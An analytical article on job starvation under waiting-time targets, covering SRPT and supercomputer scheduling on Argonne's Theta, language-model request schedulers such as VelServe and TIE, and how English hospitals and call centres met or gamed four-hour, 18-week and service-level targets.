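With n short jobs, the mean under shortest first is 2n/(n + 1) minutes, which is below 2 for every n. The computer so meets a 2-minute limit on the mean even if the long job waits a year while short jobs keep coming. Putting off the long job for one more short job adds 2 minutes to the total, while starting it would add 10 minutes for every short job still to come.

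If the scheduler can interrupt a running job, the corresponding rule is *shortest remaining processing time* (SRPT), which runs whichever job has the least work left. *Beyond Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares SRPT with running jobs in order of arrival in two small schedules. In one, short requests arrive at intervals after a long one, and SRPT lowers the mean completion time from 9.0 to 8.6. In the other, the short requests arrive in a burst, and SRPT delays the long request without improving the mean.

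The effect on long delays depends on how job lengths vary. Li and colleagues cite proofs that when extremely long jobs are very rare, the chance of a long delay under SRPT can shrink, as the delay gets longer, as slowly as it does when a server always interrupts its work for the newest job. When such jobs are more common (a heavy tail), rules that readily interrupt long jobs can do well even on the longest delays.

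### A supercomputer's job log

On a supercomputer, a job can also starve because it needs many processors at once. *Deep Reinforcement Agent for Scheduling in HPC* (Fan, Lan and colleagues, 2021) studied this using the log of Theta, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory with 4,360 nodes for ordinary jobs. The smallest job Theta accepted used 128 nodes. When 34 jobs of this size are running, only 8 nodes are free, and a 4,000-node job can't start until all but two of the small jobs have ended. If the scheduler starts another small job whenever one ends, the large job never starts.

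Supercomputer schedulers usually prevent this with a *reservation*. When too few nodes are free for the chosen job, the scheduler reserves nodes for it at the earliest time enough will be free. Meanwhile, it runs smaller jobs that will end before that time on the idle nodes, which is called *backfilling*.

Fan and colleagues built both features into a learned scheduler, DRAS. It picks one of up to 50 jobs at the front of the queue and starts it if it fits. Otherwise, it reserves nodes for that job and then picks other jobs to fill the gaps. They trained two versions, DRAS-PG and DRAS-DQL, with different learning methods on two months of the log and on artificial jobs with similar patterns. They used a third month to check the training and tested both versions on the remaining 21 months, in a simulator that replayed the recorded arrivals and run times.

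| Scheduler | Reservations | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with backfilling | Yes | 13 days |
| DRAS-PG | Yes | 16 days |
| DRAS-DQL | Yes | 20 days |
| Optimiser | No | About twice as long as DRAS |
| Bin packing | No | 95 days |
| Decima-PG, a learned scheduler | No | 170 days |
| Random choice | No | 170 days |

Bin packing always starts the largest job that fits, but it still starved large jobs because a job that needs nearly the whole machine rarely fits. On this measure, Decima-PG did no better than choosing jobs at random.

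First come, first served had the shortest maximum wait but a poor average. DRAS shortened waits for jobs that could start immediately or fill a gap in the schedule, but jobs with reservations waited slightly longer.

### A reward for old jobs, or a reservation

The reward for DRAS on Theta already included a term for long waits. Each decision earned

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\text{mean wait of chosen jobs}}{\text{longest wait in the queue}}+\frac{\text{mean size of chosen jobs}}{\text{all nodes}}+\frac{\text{nodes in use}}{\text{all nodes}}\right).$$

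The optimiser had the same stated objective, but its longest wait was about twice as long, at roughly five weeks. A reward for choosing old jobs was therefore not enough to keep the longest wait close to that of first come, first served.

One likely reason is that the optimiser considers only which set of jobs is best to start now. Suppose 500 nodes are free and a 4,000-node job has waited ten days. The optimiser can't start the large job, so it gets no reward for that job's age. Starting three 128-node jobs would use 384 of the free nodes and add about 0.03 to the reward, so it starts them. It does the same at the next decision, and the large job never gets its nodes. A reservation would set nodes aside for the large job without any learning. A learning method that counts future rewards could also find that leaving nodes idle brings more reward later, but it would first have to forgo small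 rewards for hours.

The age term is also weak because it is a ratio. Choosing only the oldest job earns the full third of a point whether that job has waited one day or 100. The squared-wait penalty for traffic signals, by contrast, keeps growing as long as someone is left in line.

The table can't show exactly how much the reservations contributed, because the schedulers did not all have the same reward. Bin packing, random choice and first come, first served use no reward, and Fan and colleagues don't state which reward Decima-PG received. The optimiser shared DRAS's objective, but it made no reservations, didn't plan ahead and lacked the 50-job window that favours older jobs. A clean test would train DRAS twice with the same reward and window, once with reservations and once without.

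Other results do suggest that reservations mattered. DRAS-PG reserved nodes for only 7.6% of jobs, but those jobs used 55% of the computing time. It reserved nodes for almost all large jobs and for most of the few jobs that waited more than 300 hours.

Once a job has a reservation, its remaining wait is limited. No job on Theta ran for more than a day, and the scheduler stops any job that exceeds its declared run time, so all the nodes become free within a day. But DRAS doesn't have to reserve nodes for any particular job, and it could in principle pass over the same job repeatedly. The waits of 16 and 20 days were the longest in one replay, and the design doesn't guarantee that no job will wait longer.

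### A timeout for language-model requests

Language models produce an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so a scheduler that serves the shortest first has to rely on estimates.

*Clairvoyant* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes a program for small servers that handle one request at a time. The program uses the wording of each request to estimate how likely the answer is to be long, and sends the server the request with the lowest estimate. It ranked pairs of requests, one with a short answer and one with a long answer, correctly in 62% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. On data from sources it had not trained on, this fell to between 53% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The wording of a request can therefore make it wait as if its answer were long, even when the answer is short.

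The program also has a timeout rule to protect long requests. Sundaresan tested the program with bursts of 100 simultaneous requests, half short and half long, on a desktop graphics card. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, the median time to complete a short request fell from 159 to 38 seconds, while the median for long requests rose from 189 to 240 seconds. The 99th percentile for long requests hardly changed. It was 361 seconds when requests were served in order of arrival and 368 seconds under the program.

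However, a test with a burst of requests can't show starvation. No requests arrive after the burst, so the server finishes the last one at about the same time whatever order it serves them in.

Sundaresan defines the timeout's threshold in one place as three times the mean wait of short requests, and in another as three times their mean service time. The second definition gives 6 to 10.5 seconds. With a threshold of 10.5 seconds, nearly the whole burst would have been overdue after the first few answers, and the program would have served the rest in order of arrival. Short requests would then have gained little, so the test must have used a much longer threshold or none.

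In another test, 30 requests from recorded conversations arrived at random times at a server with a stated load of 0.80. The median wait for short requests fell from 10.5 to 1.7 seconds. The 99th-percentile wait for long requests was 190 seconds with the timeout and 195 seconds in order of arrival. Under shortest first without a timeout, the longest wait for a long request was reportedly more than 300 seconds. The 190-second wait is about 30 times a 6-second threshold, although Sundaresan describes the threshold as a deterministic upper bound on delay. The rule determines which request goes next, so it can't prevent a long wait under overload.

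These numbers are also inconsistent. The mean service time was supposedly 6.2 seconds, so 30 requests amount to 186 seconds of work, and a server that works whenever requests are waiting couldn't have kept any of them waiting for 300 seconds. The throughput Sundaresan reports, 0.059 requests a second, would imply a load of about 0.37. The timeout plausibly shortened the longest waits, but it is uncertain by how much.

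A larger simulation, with 2,000 requests per run at a load of 0.74, shows how much the timeout slows short requests. When answer lengths varied widely, short requests spent a median of 20.6 seconds in the system when served in order of arrival, 8.2 seconds under shortest first and 13.4 seconds with the default timeout. The timeout therefore removed about 40% of the improvement from shortest first. When lengths varied less, the median for short requests was slightly longer with the default timeout (11.1 seconds) than in order of arrival (10.7 seconds).

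Thresholds shorter than the default gave short requests faster service in every setting. This is strange because a threshold of zero is the same as serving requests in order of arrival, so very short thresholds should remove the advantage. Someone should repeat this simulation before using it to choose a threshold.

### Deadlines that grow with the prompt

Larger servers work on many requests at once. For each request, the server first processes the *prompt*, the text sent with the request, and then generates the answer. Prompts range from a single question to a long document, but the server can measure each one's length when it arrives.

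*VelServe* (Datta, Khare and colleagues, 2026) serves the prompt with the least text left to read. To protect long prompts, it sets the deadline for the first token at three times the time an idle server would need to read the prompt, or at one second if that is longer. A prompt that takes 10 seconds to read has a deadline of 30 seconds, so it can spend 20 seconds waiting for other requests.

This leads to a simple condition on load. Suppose a prompt needs s seconds alone, and shorter prompts take a share u of the server's reading capacity. The long prompt gets the remaining share, 1 − u, so it finishes after about s/(1 − u) seconds. It meets the deadline if

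$$\frac{s}{1-u}\le 3s, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad u\le \frac{2}{3}.$$

By this calculation, the 10-second prompt takes 20 seconds when shorter work uses half the capacity, 30 seconds when it uses two thirds and 50 seconds when it uses 80%. The calculation ignores bursts and the work already in line, which both add delay, so a long prompt can miss its deadline even when shorter work uses less than two thirds of the capacity on average.

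Datta and colleagues tested the scheduler for 40 minutes on Qwen3-8B, with an average of one request a second. They used artificial requests, of which 75% had short prompts, 20% had medium ones and 5% had very long ones of 64,000 to 120,000 tokens. The table compares the scheduler with vLLM, a standard server that takes requests in order of arrival.

| Prompts | Scheduler | Median time to first token | First token on time | No first token in 300 seconds |
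|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Order of arrival | 30.6 s | 19.8% | 0% |
| Short | VelServe | 0.2 s | 99.8% | 0% |
| Very long | Order of arrival | 39.9 s | 44.5% | 0% |
| Very long | VelServe | 23.3 s | 66.4% | 19.1% |
| All | Order of arrival | 33.1 s | 20.5% | 0% |
| All | VelServe | 0.3 s | 96.6% | 1.4% |

VelServe gave almost everyone much better service. More of the very long prompts met their deadline than when requests were served in order of arrival, and their median time also fell. But 19.1% of them, about 21 of 110, received nothing within five minutes, while the standard server gave every request a first token in that time. VelServe's result would meet a requirement that 90% of all requests be on time, but would fail if that requirement applied separately to each prompt length.

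The order of service may not be the only cause. VelServe also reads less text per step than the standard server, which leaves less capacity for prompts. It does this to keep answers already in progress from stalling. Niyama, an earlier deadline-aware scheduler, had a similar problem, with 20% of the very long prompts timing out.

When a request could no longer meet its deadline even on an idle server, VelServe's scheduler moves it behind all the requests that could still be on time. A chance constraint gives a controller an incentive to neglect people who are already late in the same way, but here the designers wrote the rule into the program. The rule helps other requests meet their deadlines, but under sustained load a late request may wait almost indefinitely.

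Datta and colleagues also tried giving priority to prompts close to their deadlines, in a test with a larger model and prompt lengths from a real service. At 0.6 requests a second, this lowered the share of requests that met their targets from 89.4% to 85.1%. It didn't increase the number of medium or long prompts served on time, because the server didn't have enough capacity for reading prompts.

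They also measured the gaps between tokens within an answer, and found that the result depends heavily on whether one counts late gaps or answers with a late gap. If 1% of steps are late at random, 99% of all gaps are on time, but an answer of 300 tokens has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of at least one late gap. Datta and colleagues therefore take the 99th percentile of the gaps within each answer. Under two earlier schedulers, 89% to 98% of requests had a 90th-percentile gap within 150 milliseconds, but only 62% to 74% had a 99th-percentile gap within that limit.

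### CVaR of a request's length

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) introduces a scheduler called TIE that ranks requests partly by CVaR. The outcome X in its formula is the length of one request's answer, which varies because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The scheduler serves requests in order of increasing score:

$$\text{score}=\mathbb{E}[X]+\beta\,\text{CVaR}_{90\%}(X).$$

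The weight β rises from 0.1 to at most 0.5 as the queue grows. Suppose one request always produces 300 tokens, while another produces 100 tokens nine times out of ten and 1,500 tokens otherwise. Their means are 300 and 240, so a scheduler that uses only the mean serves the uncertain request first. Their CVaRs are 300 and 1,500. With β = 0.1, the scores are 330 and 390, so the predictable request goes first.

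The CVaR term protects people queued behind a request that may turn out to be long, but it makes the person who sent that request wait longer. The score does not limit the average of the longest waits across everyone in the queue, as a CVaR limit on waits would.

The measured benefit therefore comes mainly from a better version of shortest job first. With the model Llama 3 8B and 100 requests a second drawn from recorded conversations, the mean time to the first token was 128 seconds when requests were served in order of arrival, 52 seconds when the scheduler ranked them by mean length alone, and 48 seconds when it added the CVaR term. The term also lowered the 90th percentile from 145 to 131 seconds. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* does not report the longest wait or any percentile above the 90th, so the slowest 10% of requests could have waited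 much longer.

To prevent starvation, TIE uses a separate rule that multiplies a waiting request's score by 0.9 every 30 seconds. A request with ten times another's score therefore needs about 11 minutes to reach the other's starting score. All scores fall at the same rate, so the order of two waiting requests stays the same as long as β does. This is equivalent to adding

$$\frac{30}{\ln(1/0.9)}\ln(\text{score}) \approx 285\,\ln(\text{score})$$

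seconds to each request's arrival time and then serving in order of the adjusted times. A request can be overtaken only by others that arrive within a fixed period after it. This rules out the endless postponement of the 10-minute job, provided the server can keep up with the work. The experiments never switch this rule off, so they don't show how much difference it made.

### Limiting how far a short job can jump ahead

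Li and colleagues also use adjusted arrival times, but derive the adjustment from theory about long delays. Their scheduler builds on a rule called γ-Boost, which moves a job's arrival time back by a "boost" that is larger for shorter jobs. When the length w is known, the boost is

$$b(w)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-e^{-\gamma w}}\right).$$

The designer chooses γ. With γ = 0.1 per minute, a 2-minute job gets a boost of 17.1 minutes and a 10-minute job gets 4.6 minutes. The shorter job can therefore go first only if it arrives less than 12.5 minutes after the longer one.

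In the earlier schedule, the long job starts at minute 14 instead of minute 60, after the seven short jobs that arrive in the first 12 minutes. The other 23 short jobs then wait 10 minutes each, so the mean wait rises from 1.9 to 7.9 minutes. The increase is this large because the computer has no capacity beyond what the short jobs use, so it never catches up after running the long job. With some spare capacity, the delay would shrink as the queue cleared.

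A larger γ brings the order closer to first come, first served and reduces the advantage of short jobs. When job lengths are unknown, the boost depends on how much service a job has already received, so the scheduler doesn't need to predict the length of an answer.

Under suitable conditions, no rule that doesn't know job lengths can make very long delays rarer than this kind of rule does. The proof applies to a single server that handles one job at a time and gets few extremely long jobs. Language-model servers handle many requests together, and interrupting a request can take up a lot of memory or computing time because the server has to keep or rebuild the memory of its partial answer. Li and colleagues take this into account when choosing which requests to interrupt.

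On recorded workloads, they report that the 99th percentile of the time to complete an answer was up to 35–50% lower than under SRPT with perfect knowledge of answer lengths, and the time to the first token was 34–47% lower. Better predictions alone would therefore not have fixed the slow tail, because SRPT uses predictions to lower the mean completion time. The 99th percentile leaves out the slowest 1% of requests, so it can't show whether any request starved.

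### What recordings and real servers reveal

Tests with artificial workloads can greatly overstate how much traffic a server can handle. Datta and colleagues measured the highest rate at which at least 90% of requests met their targets. With the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, VelServe handled 1.29 requests a second on the artificial mix. The rate fell to less than half that when they used prompt lengths from a real service, because the service received far fewer short prompts than the designers had assumed. In a replay of that service's recorded requests, the rate was 0.45 a second.

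A real server also has delays that a simple simulator leaves out. VelServe leaves some time unused in each step to absorb them. When Datta and colleagues set this margin to 9.4 milliseconds, based on measurements made in advance, 47.6% of requests met their targets at one request a second. When the program measured its own delays under load, it set the margin to about 48 milliseconds, and 99.6% of requests met their targets.

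Even a real server can look reliable in a short test. Most of these tests measured two minutes of traffic at each request rate. In a ten-minute run at 0.8 requests a second, 7.6% of requests missed their targets under VelServe, all because the host computer paused once.

Replayed logs can't show how users would have reacted to a different scheduler. Fan and colleagues note that long waits discourage users from submitting large jobs. A scientist whose job had been in line for three months would probably cancel it, split it into smaller jobs or use another machine. The replay keeps the job in line and submits that scientist's later jobs at their original times. The 170-day wait therefore shows how strongly the rule disadvantages large jobs, but a real queue might never record such a wait. Some large jobs may also be missing from the log because waits on Theta were already long enough to deter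 users from submitting them.

The longest wait in the Theta replay is also a single observation for each scheduler. The log covers 21 months and more than 100,000 jobs, but all the schedulers faced the same sequence of busy and quiet weeks. A log from another period might have changed the differences between the longest waits of 13, 16 and 20 days. The gap between 20 and 170 days is much less likely to be due to chance.

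Users who give up can also make a language-model server's records look better. Sundaresan's program deletes a request from the queue if the user disconnects, so a record of completed requests would omit that wait. Datta and colleagues keep a request in the results as a failure if it gets no answer within 300 seconds, but a wait of six minutes then counts the same as one that would never have ended. To detect starvation, an operator would need to record how long each request had waited when it left the queue, including requests whose users gave up, and how long each request still in the queue has waited so far.

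## Observed services with waiting-time targets: hospitals and call centres

Since December 2004, every public emergency department in England has worked under a chance constraint. At first, departments had to admit, transfer or discharge at least 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the share to 95% in November 2010 (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*). NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, still gives 95% as the operational standard (NHS England, 2026).

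The four hours include examination and treatment, so the standard limits the whole stay rather than the wait before service starts. A patient who sees a doctor after ten minutes can still stay longer than four hours if no bed is free on the ward.

Hospitals now fall far short of 95%, and the government has set lower interim targets. The target for March 2026 was 78%. Hospitals reached 77.1% that month and 76.9% in April, according to NHS Providers' *Activity Tracker* (2026). The target for 2026/27 to 2028/29 is 82% (Nuffield Trust, *A&E waiting times*, 2026).

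These figures combine large hospital departments with walk-in centres for minor injuries, where most visits are short. In January 2026, 72.5% of all patients left within four hours, but the share was 58.1% in the hospital departments led by senior doctors, according to experimental data cited by NHS Providers (2026).

The standard doesn't limit how long the remaining patients may stay, so officials count very long stays separately. LBC reported that 54,314 patients waited more than 12 hours for a bed after a doctor decided to admit them in October 2025. National Health Executive (2025) reported a larger count of 164,880 patients who spent at least 12 hours in a major department, measured from arrival. A patient who waits eight hours for the decision and another eleven for a bed appears only in the larger count. NHS England (2026) still classes the count from arrival as a statistic in development.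 By January 2026, the count from the decision to admit had risen to 71,517, and 13.1% of patients spent more than 12 hours in the department.

In October 2025, about 590,000 patients in major departments stayed longer than the four-hour limit, and 28% of them stayed at least 12 hours. On a typical day that month, about 13,000 hospital beds were occupied by people who were well enough to leave but couldn't, and emergency patients who needed those beds would have had to wait under any rule. The long stays therefore don't show that staff neglected patients who were already late.

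### As the four hours run out

Gruber and colleagues examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. In 2011/12, a hospital that met the waiting-time target for fewer than 95% of patients in any week paid the equivalent of $300 for every late patient that week, about twice its average income from a visit. An average department, with about 1,300 recorded visits a week, would have paid nothing if 65 patients were late and $19,800 if 66 were.

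Managers who kept missing the target risked losing their jobs. Computer systems tracked each stay and alerted doctors as a patient approached the limit. In interviews, managers, doctors and regulators suggested that hospitals tried to get as many patients as possible out within four hours each day, even after they had reached 95%.

The records contain a large spike in departures just before 240 minutes, but data from a major American hospital do not. To estimate the target's effect, Gruber and colleagues needed to know how long patients would have stayed without it, but no English hospital was exempt and there were no systematic records from before 2004. They therefore grouped stays into ten-minute intervals, fitted a smooth curve to those below 180 and above 400 minutes, and extended the curve across the gap. Relative to the curve, the surplus of departures just before 240 minutes matches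 the shortfall after it.

Gruber and colleagues used similar curves for treatment and deaths, after allowing for the fact that patients with longer stays tend to be sicker. They repeated the main estimates in the 2023 journal version.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Mean stay, all patients | 7 minutes shorter (4%) |
| Mean stay, patients in the range from 180 to 400 minutes | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
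| Mean stay, patients who would otherwise have been late | 59 minutes shorter |
| Admissions to a ward | 4.6 percentage points higher (12%) |
| Tests in the department | 0.1 more per patient (5%) |
| Cost of care over 30 days | About 5% higher |
| Deaths within 30 days | 0.4 percentage points lower (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | 3% lower |

The figures imply that, because of the target, roughly one patient in eight left before the limit instead of after it. Hospitals admitted some of these patients only to meet the target, since the extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital. If the reduction in deaths lasts only a year and brings no later costs, the government paid about $43,000 per year of life saved.

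A 14% fall in deaths is a large effect for such a small change in time. The estimate is valid only if the patients whom staff hurried out were similar to those who stayed past four hours. If staff had hurried the healthier ones, the death rate just before the limit would look low even if no lives had been saved. Gruber and colleagues found no such selection when they predicted each patient's risk of death from age, sex, earlier illness and arrival by ambulance. The hurried patients even had slightly worse medical histories. But these characteristics explain only about 6% of the variation in deaths, so the two groups could still have differed in ways that a doctor would notice.

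Other patterns point to time as the cause. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the most severe had the largest reductions in both time and deaths, but no larger rise in admissions. When wards were crowded, the target produced fewer extra admissions, yet the reduction in deaths was about the same. These comparisons are not causal, according to a VoxEU column on the study. A separate study of more than 5 million patients in England also associated delay with harm, finding one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

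Gruber and colleagues also examined whether the rush to meet the limit delayed other patients. When more people were close to four hours, new arrivals with an expected stay of three to four hours stayed longer, because doctors prioritised the patients about to exceed the limit. New arrivals with an expected stay under three hours did not stay longer.

The study can't show whether staff neglected patients who had already passed the limit, because its method assumes that the target has no effect on stays of more than 400 minutes. If the target had made late patients wait ten hours instead of seven, the fitted curve would have included those ten-hour stays as normal. Staff may also have rarely had to choose between patients, since in a typical hour only three or four were approaching the limit and a typical department had 3.5 doctors on duty.

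### Meeting the number by other means

In the early 2000s, the government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services that depended partly on waiting times, and managers could lose their jobs over poor results. The share of emergency patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, document five ways in which hospitals responded to the targets besides treating patients faster throughout the year:

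- Departures clustered at the four-hour mark.
- Managers brought in extra staff for the period in which officials measured performance.
- They cancelled planned operations during the same period.
- Patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours.
- To meet a separate 12-hour limit on waits for a bed, staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

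Extra staff shorten waits, but only while they are there. Holding patients in ambulances lengthens the true wait and leaves fewer ambulances for other emergencies.

Patients' accounts also differed from the official figures. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. People may misjudge how long they waited, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of 19 percentage points. Gruber and colleagues checked the final digits of recorded lengths of stay for signs of false entries and judged that fewer than 1% were wrong. Their check covers later years, and it couldn't detect time spent in an ambulance before the clock started.

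Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. An official inquiry found that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. Some services were also strongly alleged to have moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would raise the pooled percentage while people in villages waited longer. A controller can similarly meet a pooled limit by neglecting a small stream.

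One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. In queueing terms, the hospital gave priority to the stream with a limit on waits, which made patients in the other stream wait longer.

Nobody systematically audited the reported figures, so the prevalence of such practices is uncertain. The inquiries that Bevan and Hood cite found them in 7% to 33% of the organisations examined.

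### Callers who are already late

Call centres often promise to answer a set share of calls within a set time, such as 80% within 20 seconds. Koole (2013) points out that a manager who cares only about this share should give the lowest priority to callers who have waited more than 20 seconds, or wait for them to hang up.

Milner and Olsen studied a call centre that offset bad hours with good ones. Some of its customers had a contract that guaranteed a service level, and the centre gave them priority over the others only in quiet hours, when priority helps least. *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers* uses a mathematical model of a heavily loaded centre to show that this is rational if the contract limits a percentile of delay.

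Suppose a contract covers 1,000 calls a day, 200 of them during a rush. If the centre answers the other 800 within 20 seconds, it has reached 80%, and the 200 rush callers could each wait 20 minutes without a breach. During the rush, the centre can therefore serve customers without a contract, who may bring in more revenue if they are satisfied. Olsen warns in *Some phone agreements have a catch* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2005) that contract customers can even get worse service than if they had never signed.

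One remedy is to apply the limit separately to short periods, so that quiet hours can't make up for a rush. Baron and Milner (2009), in *Staffing to Maximize Profit for Call Centers with Alternate Service-Level Agreements*, analyse such contracts. But results vary widely over short periods. If a centre answers 80% of calls in time on average and gets 100 calls in an hour, the hourly result has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points even if the waits are independent. The centre would miss an hourly target of 80% almost half the time. *Service-Level Variability of Inbound Call Centers* therefore proposes choosing staff numbers from the whole distribution of results rather than from the expected result alone.

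Milner and Olsen prefer to change what the contract measures. They suggest including the second moment of delay.

### Average excess

Koole's alternative is the *average excess*, which is the mean, over all calls, of the seconds waited beyond a threshold. With a threshold of 20 seconds, a wait of 30 seconds counts as 10 and a wait of 15 seconds counts as 0.

*A discussion of service level metrics* (2010) applies the measure to groups of four calls:

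| Waits, in seconds | Mean | Answered within 20 seconds | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 30, 100 | 35 | 50% | 22.5 |
| 35, 35, 35, 35 | 35 | 0% | 15 |
| 0, 10, 24, 30 | 16 | 50% | 3.5 |

The top two groups have the same mean, although a caller in the top group waits 100 seconds. The top and bottom groups have the same service level, although their longest waits are 100 and 30 seconds, and the average excess is different for each of the three groups.

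The average excess also rises sharply when staff serve people in a bad order. At the desk with a load of 0.9, switching from order of arrival to newest first doubles the share of people who wait more than 36 minutes, from 2.5% to 5%, but raises the average excess over 36 minutes 18-fold, from 0.25 to 4.5 minutes.

Average excess is the term $\mathbb{E}[(W-\nu)^+]$ in the formula for CVaR, with the cut-off ν fixed in advance. A limit on one therefore implies a limit on the other. If the average excess over 20 seconds is at most 2 seconds, then

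$$\text{CVaR}_{95} \;\le\; 20 + \frac{2}{0.05} = 60 \text{ seconds}.$$

The fixed threshold is practical for managers because staff can add up the waiting time beyond it from a list of calls, without searching for the best cut-off or explaining to a client what the worst 5% means.

As Koole says, serving the longest-waiting caller first is optimal for average excess, but it isn't the only optimal order. As with CVaR, every late caller adds to the total excess at the same rate, so a centre could answer late callers newest first and report the same average.

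Under a contract based on average excess, a centre can still gain by letting some callers hang up, because a caller's excess stops growing when they leave. The contract would need a separate limit on abandoned calls, which some centres already have.

### The 18-week standard

For planned hospital treatment in England, the standard is for 92% of cases on the waiting list to have waited no more than 18 weeks. At the end of June 2026, the median wait was 11.9 weeks and the 92nd percentile was 38.3 weeks, more than twice the 18-week limit, according to NHS England (2026).

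This looks like the four-hour rule with a longer limit, but it gives hospitals different incentives because it applies to ages on the list rather than to completed waits. A patient who waits W weeks is on the list for all W of them and over the limit for the last W − 18. If the list is stable, Little's law gives

$$\text{share of the list over 18 weeks} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(W-18)^+]}{\mathbb{E}[W]}.$$

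On a steady waiting list, the share of patients over the limit at any moment is the average wait beyond the limit divided by the average total wait, with both averages taken over all patients. For example, if half of all patients wait 10 weeks and half wait 58, only half ever pass an 18-week limit, but 40/68, or 59%, of the patients on the list at any moment are over it. A hospital can't improve its result by abandoning patients who have passed the limit, because each one counts again every month until treatment starts.

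But under the standard, a patient who has waited 19 weeks counts the same as one who has waited 90. Treating either removes one late case from the list, so a hospital can choose whichever patient is easier to treat. The government therefore sets separate limits for very long waits. It wanted fewer than 1% of those on the list to have waited more than 52 weeks by March 2026.

The numbers in both groups have fallen. NHS England (2026) and The Independent give these figures:

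| Time on the list | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 18 weeks | 3.1 million | 2.79 million (November) | −10% |
| More than 52 weeks | 282,664 (August) | 191,493 (August) | −32% |

Newswav's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* reports that the number over 52 weeks had fallen to 156,483, or 2.2% of the list, by the end of November 2025. The group with its own limit thus shrank about three times as fast, as one would expect if hospitals gave it priority. But much of the difference could come from a general speeding-up, which reduces the number of very long waits by the largest proportion. If the times people had waited so far followed an exponential distribution on a list of constant length, a 10% fall in cases over 18 weeks would by itself come with a 26% fall in cases over a year.

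The 18-week percentage can also improve while the number of cases waiting over 18 weeks grows. In March 2026, the list stood at 7.11 million, with 65.3% of cases within 18 weeks. By September, it had grown to 7.38 million, according to COVER's *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026), and almost 66% of cases were within 18 weeks, the best result in five years according to NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026). The number over 18 weeks therefore rose from about 2.47 million to just over 2.5 million. Every new referral starts with a wait of zero and so raises the share within 18 weeks, although NHS England describes the improvement as coming despite record referrals.

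England set stricter limits on the longest hospital waits in the early 2000s. Nobody was to wait more than 12 months for a first planned admission by March 2003, or more than 9 months by March 2004. By March 2003, English hospitals reported virtually no waits over 12 months. The share of patients on the list who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

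This is better evidence for a maximum wait than a before-and-after comparison, because the other three countries show what happened without the English regime. But it relies on reported waits. Auditors found that nine hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and a later check of 41 organisations found deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood conclude that the size of the genuine improvement is unknown.

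### Changes that came with the targets

New targets are usually introduced alongside other changes. In the year after the government launched its 2025 plan for planned care, hospitals added evening and weekend clinics, diagnostic centres and surgical hubs, and sent some patients straight to a test without a separate appointment. These changes shorten waits whichever limit a hospital is trying to meet, so the fall in long waits can't be credited to the targets alone.

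The decline in emergency care is just as hard to attribute. The King's Fund, a health research charity, reports that emergency admissions have risen by a third since 2011/12, while hospital beds have increased by 1%. Acute hospitals also have nearly 70,000 unfilled posts. With so little spare capacity, performance would probably have fallen well below 95% even if the government had never accepted a lower interim level.

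Bunching avoids some of these problems, because funding and staffing don't change abruptly between a stay of 239 minutes and one of 241. But it measures the limit's effect only in departments that already have the staff and computer systems introduced with the target. It can't show what would happen if a hospital replaced the four-hour rule with a limit on average excess or on every stay.

That would require some hospitals to change limits while others kept the old one. England came close to such a trial in May 2019, when fourteen hospital organisations began testing new measures of emergency care. But NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions* records that they stopped reporting their four-hour performance until May 2023, so the published figures can't be used to compare them with other hospitals on the old measure during that period.
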